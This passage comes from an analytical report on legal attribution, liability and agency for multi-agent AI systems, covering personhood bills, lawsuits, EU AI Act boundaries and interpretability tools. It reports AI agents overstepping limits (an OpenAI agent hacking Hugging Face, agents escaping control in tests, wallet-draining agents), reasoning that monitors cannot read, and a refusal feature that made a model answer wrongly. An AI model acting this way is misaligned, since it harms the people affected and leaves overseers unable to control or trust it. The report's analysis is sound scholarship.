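Other states have similar bills. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) describes one that would exclude AI, algorithms, software and machines of any type from the state's definition of a person. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would also declare AI systems non-sentient and bar anyone from marrying one. A vote can't establish whether a system is conscious, but attributing its actions to people and companies doesn't depend on that.

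A Kentucky proposal of September 2026 deals with responsibility more directly. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel wants the law to confirm that AI is not a person and can't shield anyone from criminal liability. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, describes the target as someone who uses AI to carry out a crime. That would clearly include a manager who told the purchasing system to bribe a customs officer, though she would probably be guilty already. Responsibility is harder to assign when the system offers a bribe that no human wanted or expected.

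Gervais and Nay would deal with that case by looking at the earlier decision to use the system. Someone is reckless if she knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway. If the pump company's managers had seen the system offer improper payments in tests and still let it deal with customs, they could be guilty of recklessness without intending any particular bribe. Deliberately avoiding tests might not protect them, since courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. If they had tested carefully and found nothing, probably nobody would be criminally liable. Gervais and Nay accept this and prefer to keep criminal law as a backstop.

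### Keeping a human in charge

Hoel and Aguirre also want to deny AI systems the status of companies, but their reason is that they fear losing control of AI. A company can hold money, rent computers and employ people, so a system that controlled one could acquire the means to keep itself running. This objection is strong against the company without members that Bayern described, where no owner remains to dismiss the software. It is weaker when a human owner can replace the AI manager at any time, although that power offers little protection if the owner never checks what the manager is doing.

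Attribution has its own control problem, because a claimant has to find the principal before suing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent exists and has permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for it, a problem it calls the legal attribution gap. The gap also affects who gets the benefits, such as ownership of a valuable supplier list that the market researcher has compiled.

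The proposed remedy is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An independent register would list each AI system as a legal object and link it to one or more identified legal persons. A machine-readable legal document, cryptographically tied to the system, would set out what the system may do. Software would check each act against the document as it happened, and the responsible person could withdraw the system's authority altogether.

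In the valve case, the supplier's software could look up the purchasing system and find the pump company's name. If the legal document had allowed only parts that appear in a current pump design, the check would have stopped the deposit. But somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and the pump company didn't when it gave its checker a budget and a list of approved suppliers. The foundry's problem is even harder to prevent with a rule, which would have to distinguish an encouraging remark from ordinary politeness.

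The proposal suits multi-component systems well. Blycha and colleagues count several AI agents acting together as an AI agent, so the pump company could register the whole system once. If several suppliers were responsible, the register could name them all, but contracts or a court would still have to settle how much each one pays. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions, so nobody yet knows whether the checks would work at the intended speed and scale.

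### AI agents without an owner

A register does not help with systems that nobody registers. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, the Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock classifies AI agents by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to a responsible party. He calls Air Canada's chatbot a Pomeranian because it was fairly harmless and had an obvious owner. He calls a military system a pit bull because it is dangerous but has an owner who can train it. He calls an agent a wolf if it empties people's cryptocurrency wallets and has no clear owner.

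Gervais and Nay compare AI systems to animals to argue for attributing what the systems do to people and companies. The law makes owners pay for harm their dangerous animals cause without deciding what the animals intended, and they think AI is an easier case because people engineer AI systems, unlike animals. Weinstock doubts that harm will always be traceable to a principal. He imagines thousands of layers of AI agents reporting to one another, and old agents that keep running after everyone has forgotten them.

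Every system has a maker, but a victim has to be able to prove who it was. Weinstock suggests that the law might eventually let such agents sue and be sued, perhaps through something like incorporation. Legal personhood would help a victim only if the agent had money and a court could reach it, and an agent that steals cryptocurrency has strong reason to avoid both courts and registration.

Motor insurance offers a better model. In Britain, insurers jointly fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, so a cyclist can be compensated after a hit-and-run even if nobody finds the car. Gervais and Nay mention pooled compensation funds as one way to pay for harm from AI. A levy on AI developers could compensate the victims of ownerless systems, and banks and online shops could refuse to deal with any agent that has no registered owner. Weinstock proposes a similar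 refusal for agents without the equivalent of a dog collar.

### What happened after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Fourie observed that nobody had ascribed the agents' actions in this and similar incidents at Anthropic to OpenAI or Anthropic. California has since come close to doing so. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, make it change its practices and take away any profits it made from those practices.

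OpenAI itself had announced the incident and described the agent as its own. Its spokesperson responded to the lawsuit by saying that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked to address "misaligned model activity". He also said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. So OpenAI accepted the job of investigating and preventing such incidents, but this is not an admission of legal liability.

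The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than eighty times during testing, but refused to give full details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This allegation matters even when everybody knows whose agent it was, because attribution depends on evidence that the defendant usually holds.

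The case supports attribution in one respect, because California easily found a defendant without giving the agent a legal identity. But the state doesn't have to prove that the agent's hacking was legally OpenAI's act, because it is suing over the company's own conduct. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. The lawsuit therefore won't necessarily test *respondeat superior* or the five factors. The remedies also wouldn't compensate Hugging Face, which would need to bring its own claim.

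In an earlier lawsuit, filed on 1 June, Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the dangers of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the claims. The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for allegedly reckless and wilful conduct. If that succeeded, executives would have a reason to care about safety that fining a chatbot could not give them. The claims in both cases are still allegations, and courts may reject them.

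### Whether payment closes the gap

The most serious objection to attribution is that sometimes no one is at fault. Negligence requires a careless person, and in the foundry's case there may not be one.

Strict liability solves the financial part of this problem. A legislature could make the pump company pay for any loss its system causes, even if nobody was at fault. The statute would have to include financial losses expressly, since strict liability usually covers injury and property damage. Blycha and colleagues regard the choice as open, and warn that companies may avoid AI agents if they can't measure and insure the risk. That is a drawback, but the foundry's six employees are also harmed if nobody pays.

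But paying compensation doesn't make anybody blameworthy. The pump company may even find it cheaper to compensate a foundry every few years than to connect its components properly. Somebody is then at fault, because the company knows what its system does. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents already make it foreseeable that AI agents will exceed their instructions, so cases where nobody is to blame should become rarer.

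Even where nobody is to blame, the people involved may owe the foundry something other than money. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would still think less of the driver if he felt only what a bystander feels. The pump company's managers could likewise apologise and help the foundry's workers without having done wrong, and an insurer's payment is a poor substitute for that.

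Whether anyone deserves blame may depend on whether a company can be a moral agent. If List and Pettit are right that it can, and a court can properly treat the system's acts as the company's, then perhaps the company encouraged the foundry, knew that it had, and abandoned it to save 3%. The foundry's owner could reasonably resent that, and there would be no gap in responsibility. If Velasquez is right that a company cannot be a moral agent, attributing the acts to it only decides who pays, and nobody has wronged the owner.

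## Whether the components form one unit

Every view that counts the purchasing system as an agent, and every proposal to give it a legal identity, assumes that its six components form one unit. The foundry's owner can't sensibly resent "the system" if nothing holds the negotiator and the planner together. People must also be able to tell what is part of the system, and it must remain the same system when engineers change it. None of this requires the single conscious subject that Hoel and Aguirre look for in a natural person, since a company has a looser unity without one.

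### Emergence is not yet agency

People who think a group of AI models has become something more than its members often point to emergence. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, describes emergent phenomena as appearing at the level of a whole system and arising from the interaction of its parts. Knowing each part separately might not be enough to predict them. On the weak account of emergence, the parts and their interactions fully explain the result, while on the strong account, the whole has causal powers that the parts lack.

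Kim discusses single neural networks, not groups, and thinks their abilities are only weakly emergent. Kim therefore finds it as bizarre to ascribe human-like agency to them as to personify the growth of a crystal. This inference is too hasty, because human decisions may well be weakly emergent from nerve cells, and people are still agents. But emergence is also poor evidence for agency. A flock of starlings can swerve away from a hawk as if it had decided to, even though each bird is only keeping up with its neighbours.

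### How group size changes what language models choose

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies emergence with a simple naming game. Two members of a population meet at random, and each picks one of two words without knowing the other's choice. If the words match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each member has a record of its last five meetings and instructions to maximise its own score. The instructions don't mention the rest of the population, and there is no reward for getting everyone to agree.

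Each population consisted of copies of a single model (QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1). Running thousands of copies would have cost too much, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, and simulated the players from those probabilities. They used eleven pairs of words with social associations, such as "her" and "his". A model's individual bias is its preference between the two words before the first meeting, and the collective bias is how often a population settles on one word rather than the other.

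In populations of 24, the group's preference could differ from a single copy's in three ways. Groups of GPT-4o and groups of Llama both strengthened an initial preference for "Mexican" over "American", developed a preference for "African" over "White" from a neutral start, and tended to settle on "gay" although a single copy of either model initially leaned towards "straight". The group's preference also depended heavily on the model. All four models began with nearly the same attitude to "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his".

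Larger groups were usually more predictable. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" was 59.9% with three members, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with a hundred and 100% with a thousand. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two members, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about ten thousand, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" happened only in groups of six or more. However, large Llama populations often failed to agree on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more".

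In a small group, a few lucky matches can fill everybody's memory with the same word. In a large group, luck averages out, and the result depends on how the model responds to each possible memory. Flint and colleagues describe this with an equation for very large populations:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of members with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that a member with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting a member with memory j. The first term counts members leaving that memory state, and the second counts members arriving. The population settles when the two balance, which usually means that everyone remembers only one word. A bias can reverse along the way. Suppose a model picks "straight" 55% of the time when its memory is empty, but leans towards "gay" after a mixture of successes and failures. The first meetings would favour "straight",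 and all the later ones would favour "gay".

These are joint effects without a shared goal. Each member's task was to earn points for itself, and both words earned the same number of points. A population that ends up saying "gay" is like List's pedestrians, whose separate movements add up to a crowd. The experiment still shows a risk for the pump company, which may run twenty copies of the negotiator at once. If the copies learn from dealing with one another, they could settle on a habit, such as favouring suppliers from one country, that no test of a single copy would reveal. It is unclear how likely this is, because the players were identical, the models are old by the standards of late 2026, and real purchasing involves far more than choosing between two words.

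### Measuring whether a group is more than its members

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl (not the Riedl who co-wrote the paper on agency law) gave groups of models a task with a common aim. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The copies can't see one another's guesses and aren't told how many are playing. After each round they are told only whether the total was too high or too low. Copies that all reason alike will raise and lower their guesses together. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so to reach a target such as 63, some copies have to behave differently from others.

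Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but none provides alone. Consider a staircase light with a switch at each end, which is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, seeing one of them tells you nothing about the light, but seeing both tells you everything. Two clocks on the same wall are the opposite case, because the second only repeats the first. Riedl's measure divides what two sources reveal into four parts:

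total information = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundant + synergistic

For the staircase, the total is 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and all of it is synergistic. In the experiment, the two sources were two members' current guesses, which were used to predict the pair's next guesses. Riedl also tested whether the group's total error predicted its own next value better than each member's guess did on its own. He compared the results with shuffled data, in which any real links between members would disappear.

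There were 200 groups for each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each copy a persona with a name, occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. In the second test, only about 3.5% of groups individually showed a significant result, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence therefore comes from the pooled results, which showed synergy under all three prompts.

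Groups prompted with only the rules had synergy but little useful coordination. Personas gave the members more stable differences, and the third prompt increased these differences further. Only the third prompt produced groups in which three members' guesses, taken together, helped predict how far the group would miss next time. Yet success rates were similar under all three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while groups using the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

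The members shared a goal in the sense that Riedl gave them all the same one. The groups with the third prompt came closest to pursuing it as a unit. But synergy doesn't show that a group is an agent, since two switches wired to the same staircase light have as much synergy as two switches can have. Riedl also cautions against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy. And if one sentence in a prompt can make a group more unified, a company could change how unified its own system is by editing its instructions, which would make unity an awkward basis for legal status.

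### Whether the parts are independent enough to form a group

Another doubt is whether there are separate agents to unite. Computer scientists, who have studied multi-agent systems since the 1980s, usually expect an intelligent agent to react to its surroundings, take the initiative, and compete or cooperate with other agents. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) accepts that language models can do the first two but doubts the third, because developers train most models alone, to answer users. Engineers then make the models cooperate through prompts, fixed workflows or a model that directs the others. In one two-model framework, the models sometimes swapped roles by mistake or got stuck messaging each other endlessly.

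La Malfa and colleagues also argue that the components of a true multi-agent system act at their own pace, as people do when they exchange emails. They found only 22 papers, out of more than 1,400, that dealt explicitly with this. They also looked at over 60 papers that mentioned emergent behaviour. Only a few defined a way to measure it, and most just described the most striking things the models did. Engineers can reply that a central coordinator is enough for most tasks, and it probably is for buying pump parts.

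This criticism applies to the purchasing system, whose components mostly wait for one another and follow an order the company set. That counts against calling the system a society of agents, but not against calling it one agent. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) distinguishes a multi-agent system, where only the members are agents, from a multi-system agent such as the human body, where the whole is an agent but its cells are not. If the planner and the negotiator have little independence, the purchasing system could be a multi-system agent with six components. But tight control over the parts can't be enough to make a system an agent, because a washing machine has that too and is not an agent.

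### What a group adds

A group of models may do better than one model only because it uses more computing power. To separate these effects, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure called collaboration gain:

Γ = performance of the group ÷ best performance of a single agent with the same resources

Suppose the purchasing system handles 84 out of 100 test orders correctly, and a single model with the same resources, which it can use to check its work or try again, handles 80. The gain is 84 ÷ 80, or 1.05, so working together helped a little. If the single model had handled 90, the gain would be 0.93, and the company would be better off using the single model. Fan and colleagues count only a gain reliably above 1 as real collaboration. Depending on the task, "the same resources" could mean the same amount of text processed, number of attempts,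 or number of tool uses.

Whether the components achieve more together than a single agent could is a good test of whether the arrangement is worthwhile, but not of whether they form one unit. A family firm is still one firm even if it would make more money with the eldest sister running it alone. The pump company may also have kept the checker separate from the negotiator to prevent fraud rather than to save time, just as businesses don't let one employee both place orders and approve payments. Nor does synergy necessarily mean that a group achieves more than one agent could. Ten agents might need synergy to find a whole number between 1 and 100, but a single agent could find it in at most seven guesses by halving the range each time.

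A better sign of unity is whether what one component learns or does constrains the others. When the market researcher recorded a valve shortage, the planner acted on it, so the system was a unit for managing stock, though its action was misguided. But the system was not a unit for giving assurances, because the planner never found out that the negotiator had encouraged the foundry to expect an order. The engineers could change this by recording assurances in the shared memory. The system could therefore become a unit gradually, one purpose at a time.

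### The approver, the rented model and the supplier's negotiator

Suppose an employee now approves each order, a developer runs the planner's language model on its own servers and rents it to the company, and one of the suppliers also uses an AI negotiator. All three affect what the pump company buys, but so do the bank and the weather. If having an effect were enough to make something part of the purchasing system, the bank and the weather would be part of it too.

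This is a version of the cognitive bloat objection, which philosophers raise against theories that extend minds beyond the skull. A scholar writing a paper relies on Google and Wikipedia, but it would be absurd to conclude that their servers are temporarily part of her mind. The philosopher Robert Rupert added that human memory works differently from external records. For example, old memories can interfere with new ones, but old entries in a notebook don't affect later entries.

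*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* argues that people and AI systems can together form a collective agent, but requires that their goals be aligned, their abilities complement each other, and their interaction be stable. Its example is a radiologist who learns when to trust an AI system's reading of scans, while the AI system improves from the radiologist's feedback. In reply to Rupert, the paper points out that such a system, unlike a notebook, is not passive. It answers the objection that this view counts too many things as part of the agent by including a component only if it is both inseparable from and indispensable to the way the whole processes information.

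The answer to Rupert is not enough on its own, since search engines also learn from the people who use them. The stricter condition excludes Google, because the scholar could use another search engine, but it also excludes things that are components. The company could quickly replace any of its twenty negotiators, yet each is part of the purchasing system while it is working. Being indispensable is also not enough to make something a component, since electricity is indispensable and isn't part of anybody's mind. It makes more sense to apply the condition to roles. The purchasing system needs something to negotiate for it, and whatever currently has that role is a component.

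On this approach, the rented model is part of the purchasing system because it acts as the planner under the pump company's instructions and with the company's memory, even though other customers may be using the same model. In the same way, a temp belongs to the team they work in, while the temping agency remains a separate business. The developer that runs the model is likewise outside the system, though it may still be liable for defects.

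The employee's position depends on how she works. If she reads each order and questions odd ones, and the system adjusts to her refusals, she and the software resemble the radiologist and the scanner, and together they may form a collective agent with a human member. If she clicks "approve" without looking, removing her would change only who gets the blame. Belonging to a larger unit doesn't cancel her own responsibility in either case, just as having a job at a company doesn't.

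The supplier's negotiator is outside the unit. It may exchange hundreds of messages with the pump company's negotiator, and neither can make a deal without the other, but one is meant to get a high price and the other a low one. The causal-games account would probably give the same result, since a model that assigned the pair a single goal would predict their reactions badly. The answer could change if both negotiators learned to keep prices high at the expense of people who buy pumps. A competition authority might then have good reason to treat their conduct as joint, but it could do so without treating them as a single agent, just as it can fine cartel members without treating them as one company.

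### How the EU counts AI systems

Companies in the European Union already have to decide where one AI system ends and another begins. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems for certain high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition doesn't limit a system to a single model. appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* notes that companies can find it hard to tell whether an AI feature is a separate system or part of a larger one, especially when they update it often or use other firms' models.

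Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), several AI systems count as a single system for this classification if they form part of a more complex one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual case. The rule expressly covers agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. It is meant to stop companies from avoiding the AI Act by dividing a risky system into harmless-looking pieces.

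Suppose the pump company builds a hiring system in which one component extracts qualifications from applications, another scores the applicants and a third invites the best to an interview. If assessed alone, the first might be exempt from the stricter rules because it performs a narrow procedural task. But since its output helps determine who gets an interview, the company would have to assess all three together. A program that books the interview rooms could be assessed separately, as long as it had no influence on who was chosen.

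On this view, the employee who approves orders isn't part of the AI system, because she isn't a machine. Adding her wouldn't change the system's classification. The European Commission explains that a provider can't avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement, though the kind of involvement can help to show that a system only does preparatory work. In any case, buying pump parts isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and the rule on credit scoring doesn't cover a tool that assesses the creditworthiness of companies only.

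The guidelines follow a sensible principle of drawing the boundary round everything that jointly shapes the decision somebody cares about. In the foundry's case, this would mean considering the negotiator's remark and the planner's cancellation together. But the rule applies to components that already "form part of" a larger system, so it partly assumes what it seems to decide. If influence on the decision were enough, the supplier's negotiator would be part of the pump company's system too.

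The guidelines are also a limited precedent because they concern only classification, not liability or agency. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The duties for the listed uses now start in December 2027.

### When engineers replace, copy or erase the system

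Changes to the planner don't affect the pump company's debts today, because the debts belong to the company, not the software. If the law made the system itself a debtor, the system's identity would matter to creditors. It already matters to anyone who has to decide whether to trust or blame the system.

A company can outlast all its parts. Every shareholder, director and employee can leave, and the company can change its name and move to another city, but it still owes what it owed before. It remains the same company mainly because of an entry in a register. A new company that buys the old one's machines and hires its staff usually doesn't take on its debts, however similar the two look. American courts make an exception when the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller.

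Suppose the purchasing system has a legal identity and owes the valve supplier £60,000. It has also promised the foundry three months' notice before it stops ordering, and last week it knowingly bought parts from a factory with locked fire exits. The table gives a suggested answer for each change engineers might then make.

| | The debt | The promise of notice | Blame for the factory order |
|---|---|---|---|
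| They replace the planner's model | Unchanged | Unchanged | Weaker, if the new planner would have refused |
| They copy the whole system | One debt, not two | One promise, not two | Belongs to the original, but both need repair |
| They erase the memory | Unchanged | Still binding, but the system needs help to keep it | Harder to direct at the system |

Debts should be the least sensitive to change, because the supplier gave credit without knowing or caring which model did the planning. If a new planner cancelled old debts, companies would replace the planner to avoid paying large bills. A promise should survive a new planner for the same reason, but somebody has to make sure the planner can find it.

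Blame depends more on what produced the act. Flint and colleagues found that models with nearly the same initial preferences led their groups to opposite words, which suggests that replacing a model can matter a great deal. A purchasing system with a new planner might therefore behave differently under the same instructions. If it would no longer buy from the factory, still resenting it is rather like resenting a company whose guilty managers have all left. A regulator may still have good reason to fine the company, because otherwise firms could escape every penalty by dismissing a few people.

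Under EU law, some changes to an AI system can create new legal duties. According to the European Commission, a business that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system already on the market can take on the duties of its provider. High-risk systems that were in use before the rules applied generally come under them only if their design changes significantly. These provisions determine who has to make sure a system is safe after a change, but they don't release anybody from an earlier debt or promise.

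Unlike a person, an AI system can be copied. If engineers duplicate the purchasing system with all its memories, both copies have a record of owing £60,000 and of promising to give notice. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if a person divided into two people with the same memories, it would be a mistake to insist that one of them must be the original. A court would still have to decide who owes the debt. It could assign the debt to whichever copy keeps the registered identity, but then the owner might move all the money to the other copy.

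Johnson & Johnson tried something similar in 2021, when it used a Texas law to split a subsidiary in two and put the claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer into one of the resulting companies, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. An appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2023. EU law on the division of public companies offers a better model for copied systems. Under that law, creditors can generally pursue the other successor companies if the one that received the debt doesn't pay, so splitting the business gives them more debtors but doesn't let them collect twice.

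A copy made after the factory order didn't place that order, so it would be odd to punish it as well. But it has the same planner and the same instructions, so it will probably do the same thing at the next opportunity, and repairing only the original leaves the fault in the copy. Once the two deal with different suppliers, each builds up its own record, and a supplier treated badly by one has less and less reason to distrust the other.

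Erasing the memory affects the system's debts, promises and conduct differently. The debt to the supplier remains, just as a company still owes its debts after its files burn, and the supplier can prove it from its own emails. The promise to the foundry is less likely to be kept, because the purchasing system no longer has a record of it and will cancel without notice unless someone restores the entry. Whether the system's conduct changes is harder to predict. In the naming game, ten copies of GPT-4o settled on "African" 72% of the time, so a group that size could well choose the other word if it restarted with empty memories. A group of a thousand would almost certainly return to the same word.

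The philosopher John Locke thought that people are responsible only for what they can be conscious of having done. On that view, erasing the system's memory would clear it of blame for the factory order. Even if Locke was wrong, there is little point in demanding reasons from a system that has lost its record of the order and of the inspection reports it had read. But if someone erased the record after a complaint arrived, a court may assume that the missing entries would have damaged the pump company's case.

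## What interpretability can and cannot show about a system's agency

When somebody has erased a system's records, or the records explain too little, investigators can try to look inside the models themselves.

"Interpretability" has two meanings. Some philosophers call a system interpretable if an observer can make sense of it as an agent by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. AI researchers use the word for explaining a model's behaviour from its inner workings. A system can be interpretable in one sense but not the other. Engineers understand a thermostat completely but gain little by treating it as an agent, whereas the orders from the purchasing system's planner make sense as attempts to keep parts in stock, even though nobody can fully trace the calculations behind them. From here on, this report uses the word only in the researchers' sense.

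### What each view could learn from the inside of a model

List's conditions for an intentional agent concern how a system works, so behaviour is only indirect evidence that a system meets them. Looking inside could reveal that a machine merely looks up prewritten replies. In the planner's case, researchers would look for an internal state that appears when the planner reads about a shortage and lasts while it draws up the order, and they would test whether changing that state changes the order.

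Evidence from inside the system could also show whether the components share a goal or have separate goals that happen to produce the same orders. If researchers found that the market researcher's choices depended on distance and the negotiator's on price, they would know that the two components had different goals before a change in prices revealed it.

Dennett has less reason to look inside a system, because he thinks reliable prediction is enough to count it as an agent. But evidence about its internals is still useful for prediction, since it may show what the system will do in situations nobody has tested.

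Interpretability alone can't answer the enactivists' question of whether a system produces itself and has needs of its own. The company's electricity bill and maintenance contracts are better evidence about that than anything in the planner's calculations. Belrose, a former interpretability researcher, argues that AI can't be conscious because software can be copied and reset, which would still be true of a model that everybody understood. Velasquez would call any intention that researchers found in a model an "as-if" intention unless somebody showed that the model was conscious.

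Lawyers have a more practical interest in interpretability, because blame can depend on what someone knew. A buyer who knew about a factory's locked fire exits has behaved worse than one who didn't, but courts usually have to infer what people knew from what they said and did. With an AI model, it may be possible to check by examining its internal workings.

### Probes, interventions and translation

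A language model processes text in a series of layers, which compute long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to detect a particular piece of information in the activations, such as whether the text is about a shortage. A lens turns activations into words without needing a separate probe for each idea. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that sorts activations into clusters and largely ignores the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed intermediate ideas that a model used in its reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses did. They present the work as preliminary.

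A probe can find information that the model never uses. To find out whether an internal state affects the model's behavior, researchers have to change that state and see whether the behavior changes.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the fall to features, which are patterns of activity that researchers have matched to concepts. Features that detect harm interacted with a feature linked to refusal, and together they drew the model's attention away from the correct option. When the researchers turned down the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

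This is close to the evidence List would want, because the feature has an identifiable role in producing the behaviour. The score of 48.1% also bears on intent. It is about what guessing would give, whereas a model that knew every answer and always chose the wrong one would have scored 0%. Together with the finding about attention, this looks more like losing track of the right answer than lying about it. But the average can't rule out lying, because the model could have deliberately answered half the questions wrongly.

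A newer approach translates activations into ordinary sentences. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. With one, an investigator could ask what outcome the planner had predicted when it wrote "4,000 valves". A court would find the answer much easier to use than a list of numbers. But a language model can give a fluent answer that is wrong, so the investigator would still have to change the activations and see whether the order changed too.

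### How far the tools reach

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because a complete account has been hard to achieve. The team has had more success translating activations into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this method, but the team does not think such tools are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

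*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the ambition to read a network as people read a computer program, from the fixed connections between its parts, and illustrates why this is difficult. A network squeezes a great many connections into limited space, so a strong connection can appear to link two parts that never work together, and a reader may mistake it for part of the mechanism. The paper studies a network with a single layer, while the models that businesses use have many.

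Investigators increasingly need evidence from inside the model. They have often relied on the reasoning that models write out before they act, but according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The pump company therefore can't assume that the planner's notes contain the real reasons for an order. Anthropic's team has also helped investigate security incidents, including one during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

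For now, interpretability tools are best suited to narrow questions about particular acts. They might support the claim that the planner expected a shortage when it wrote the order. They can't establish that the planner has no hidden goals, because that would require a much more complete account of how it works, which researchers have found very difficult to produce.

### When the goal is in none of the models

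Most of these tools work on one model at a time. The purchasing system's tendency to build up reserves might depend on an instruction to the planner never to run out of parts, on old entries in the shared memory, and on a rule that sends approved orders straight to the payment component. A researcher who examined only the planner's activations could miss most of this.

The foundry's case is harder still. Researchers might find an expectation in the negotiator that the company would order housings, and a preference for low prices in the planner. Neither component would contain a plan to mislead anyone, because the harm came from the instruction to record only agreed terms.

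Instructions, memory entries and routing rules are text or ordinary code, which an engineer can read without special tools. In this respect, a system of six components can be more transparent than one large model doing the same job, because the components have to communicate through messages. Engineers can also intervene on the whole system by deleting a memory entry or sending an order to a different component, then running the system again, for the same reason that Goel and colleagues turned a feature down.

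Access is another obstacle. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* notes that outsiders usually reach a language model through an interface, so they can send it text and see only its replies or the effects of its tools. If the pump company rents its planner, it can't probe the planner's activations. The developer can, but doesn't have the shared memory or the other components' logs. An investigator would need the cooperation of both businesses, or a court order.

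### Tracing a failure to a component and a step

Computer scientists have tried to automate part of the investigation. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether automated methods could identify which component was responsible for a failure and at which step it made the decisive error. The test used failure logs from 127 systems built from several language models, and people had marked the responsible component and the step in each log. The best method for identifying the component was right 53.5% of the time, but the best result for the step was 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

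Researchers have since worked on the problem a good deal. A survey, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), cites about ten related papers, including one that turns plain logs into diagrams of causes. In *ReCast* (2026), three more recent language models judged the logs step by step and identified the root cause about 11% to 32% of the time across two sets of failures, including the one from Zhang and colleagues. Specialised methods are improving on such results. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tracks how mistakes spread from one step to the next, and finds the right step more often than the earlier methods it was compared with. Every method in that comparison was still markedly better at finding the right component than the right step. Long logs are especially difficult because the decisive error may be far from the visible failure.

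A court shouldn't rely on tools with this record to decide who pays, but the tools could still save an engineer time by suggesting where to look first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also counts an answer as correct if it is within a fixed number of steps of the right one. This standard is reasonable for an engineer, who will read the surrounding entries anyway.

The question of which error was decisive may not have a single right answer. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest critical error that causes the failure. In the valve case, the earliest candidate is the market researcher's entry about a coming shortage. But a factory was closing a production line, so the entry may have been a fair reading of the evidence. If it was, the earliest error was the planner's decision to add valves that fit none of the company's pumps. Someone who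 thinks a checker should catch such errors might instead consider the approval decisive.

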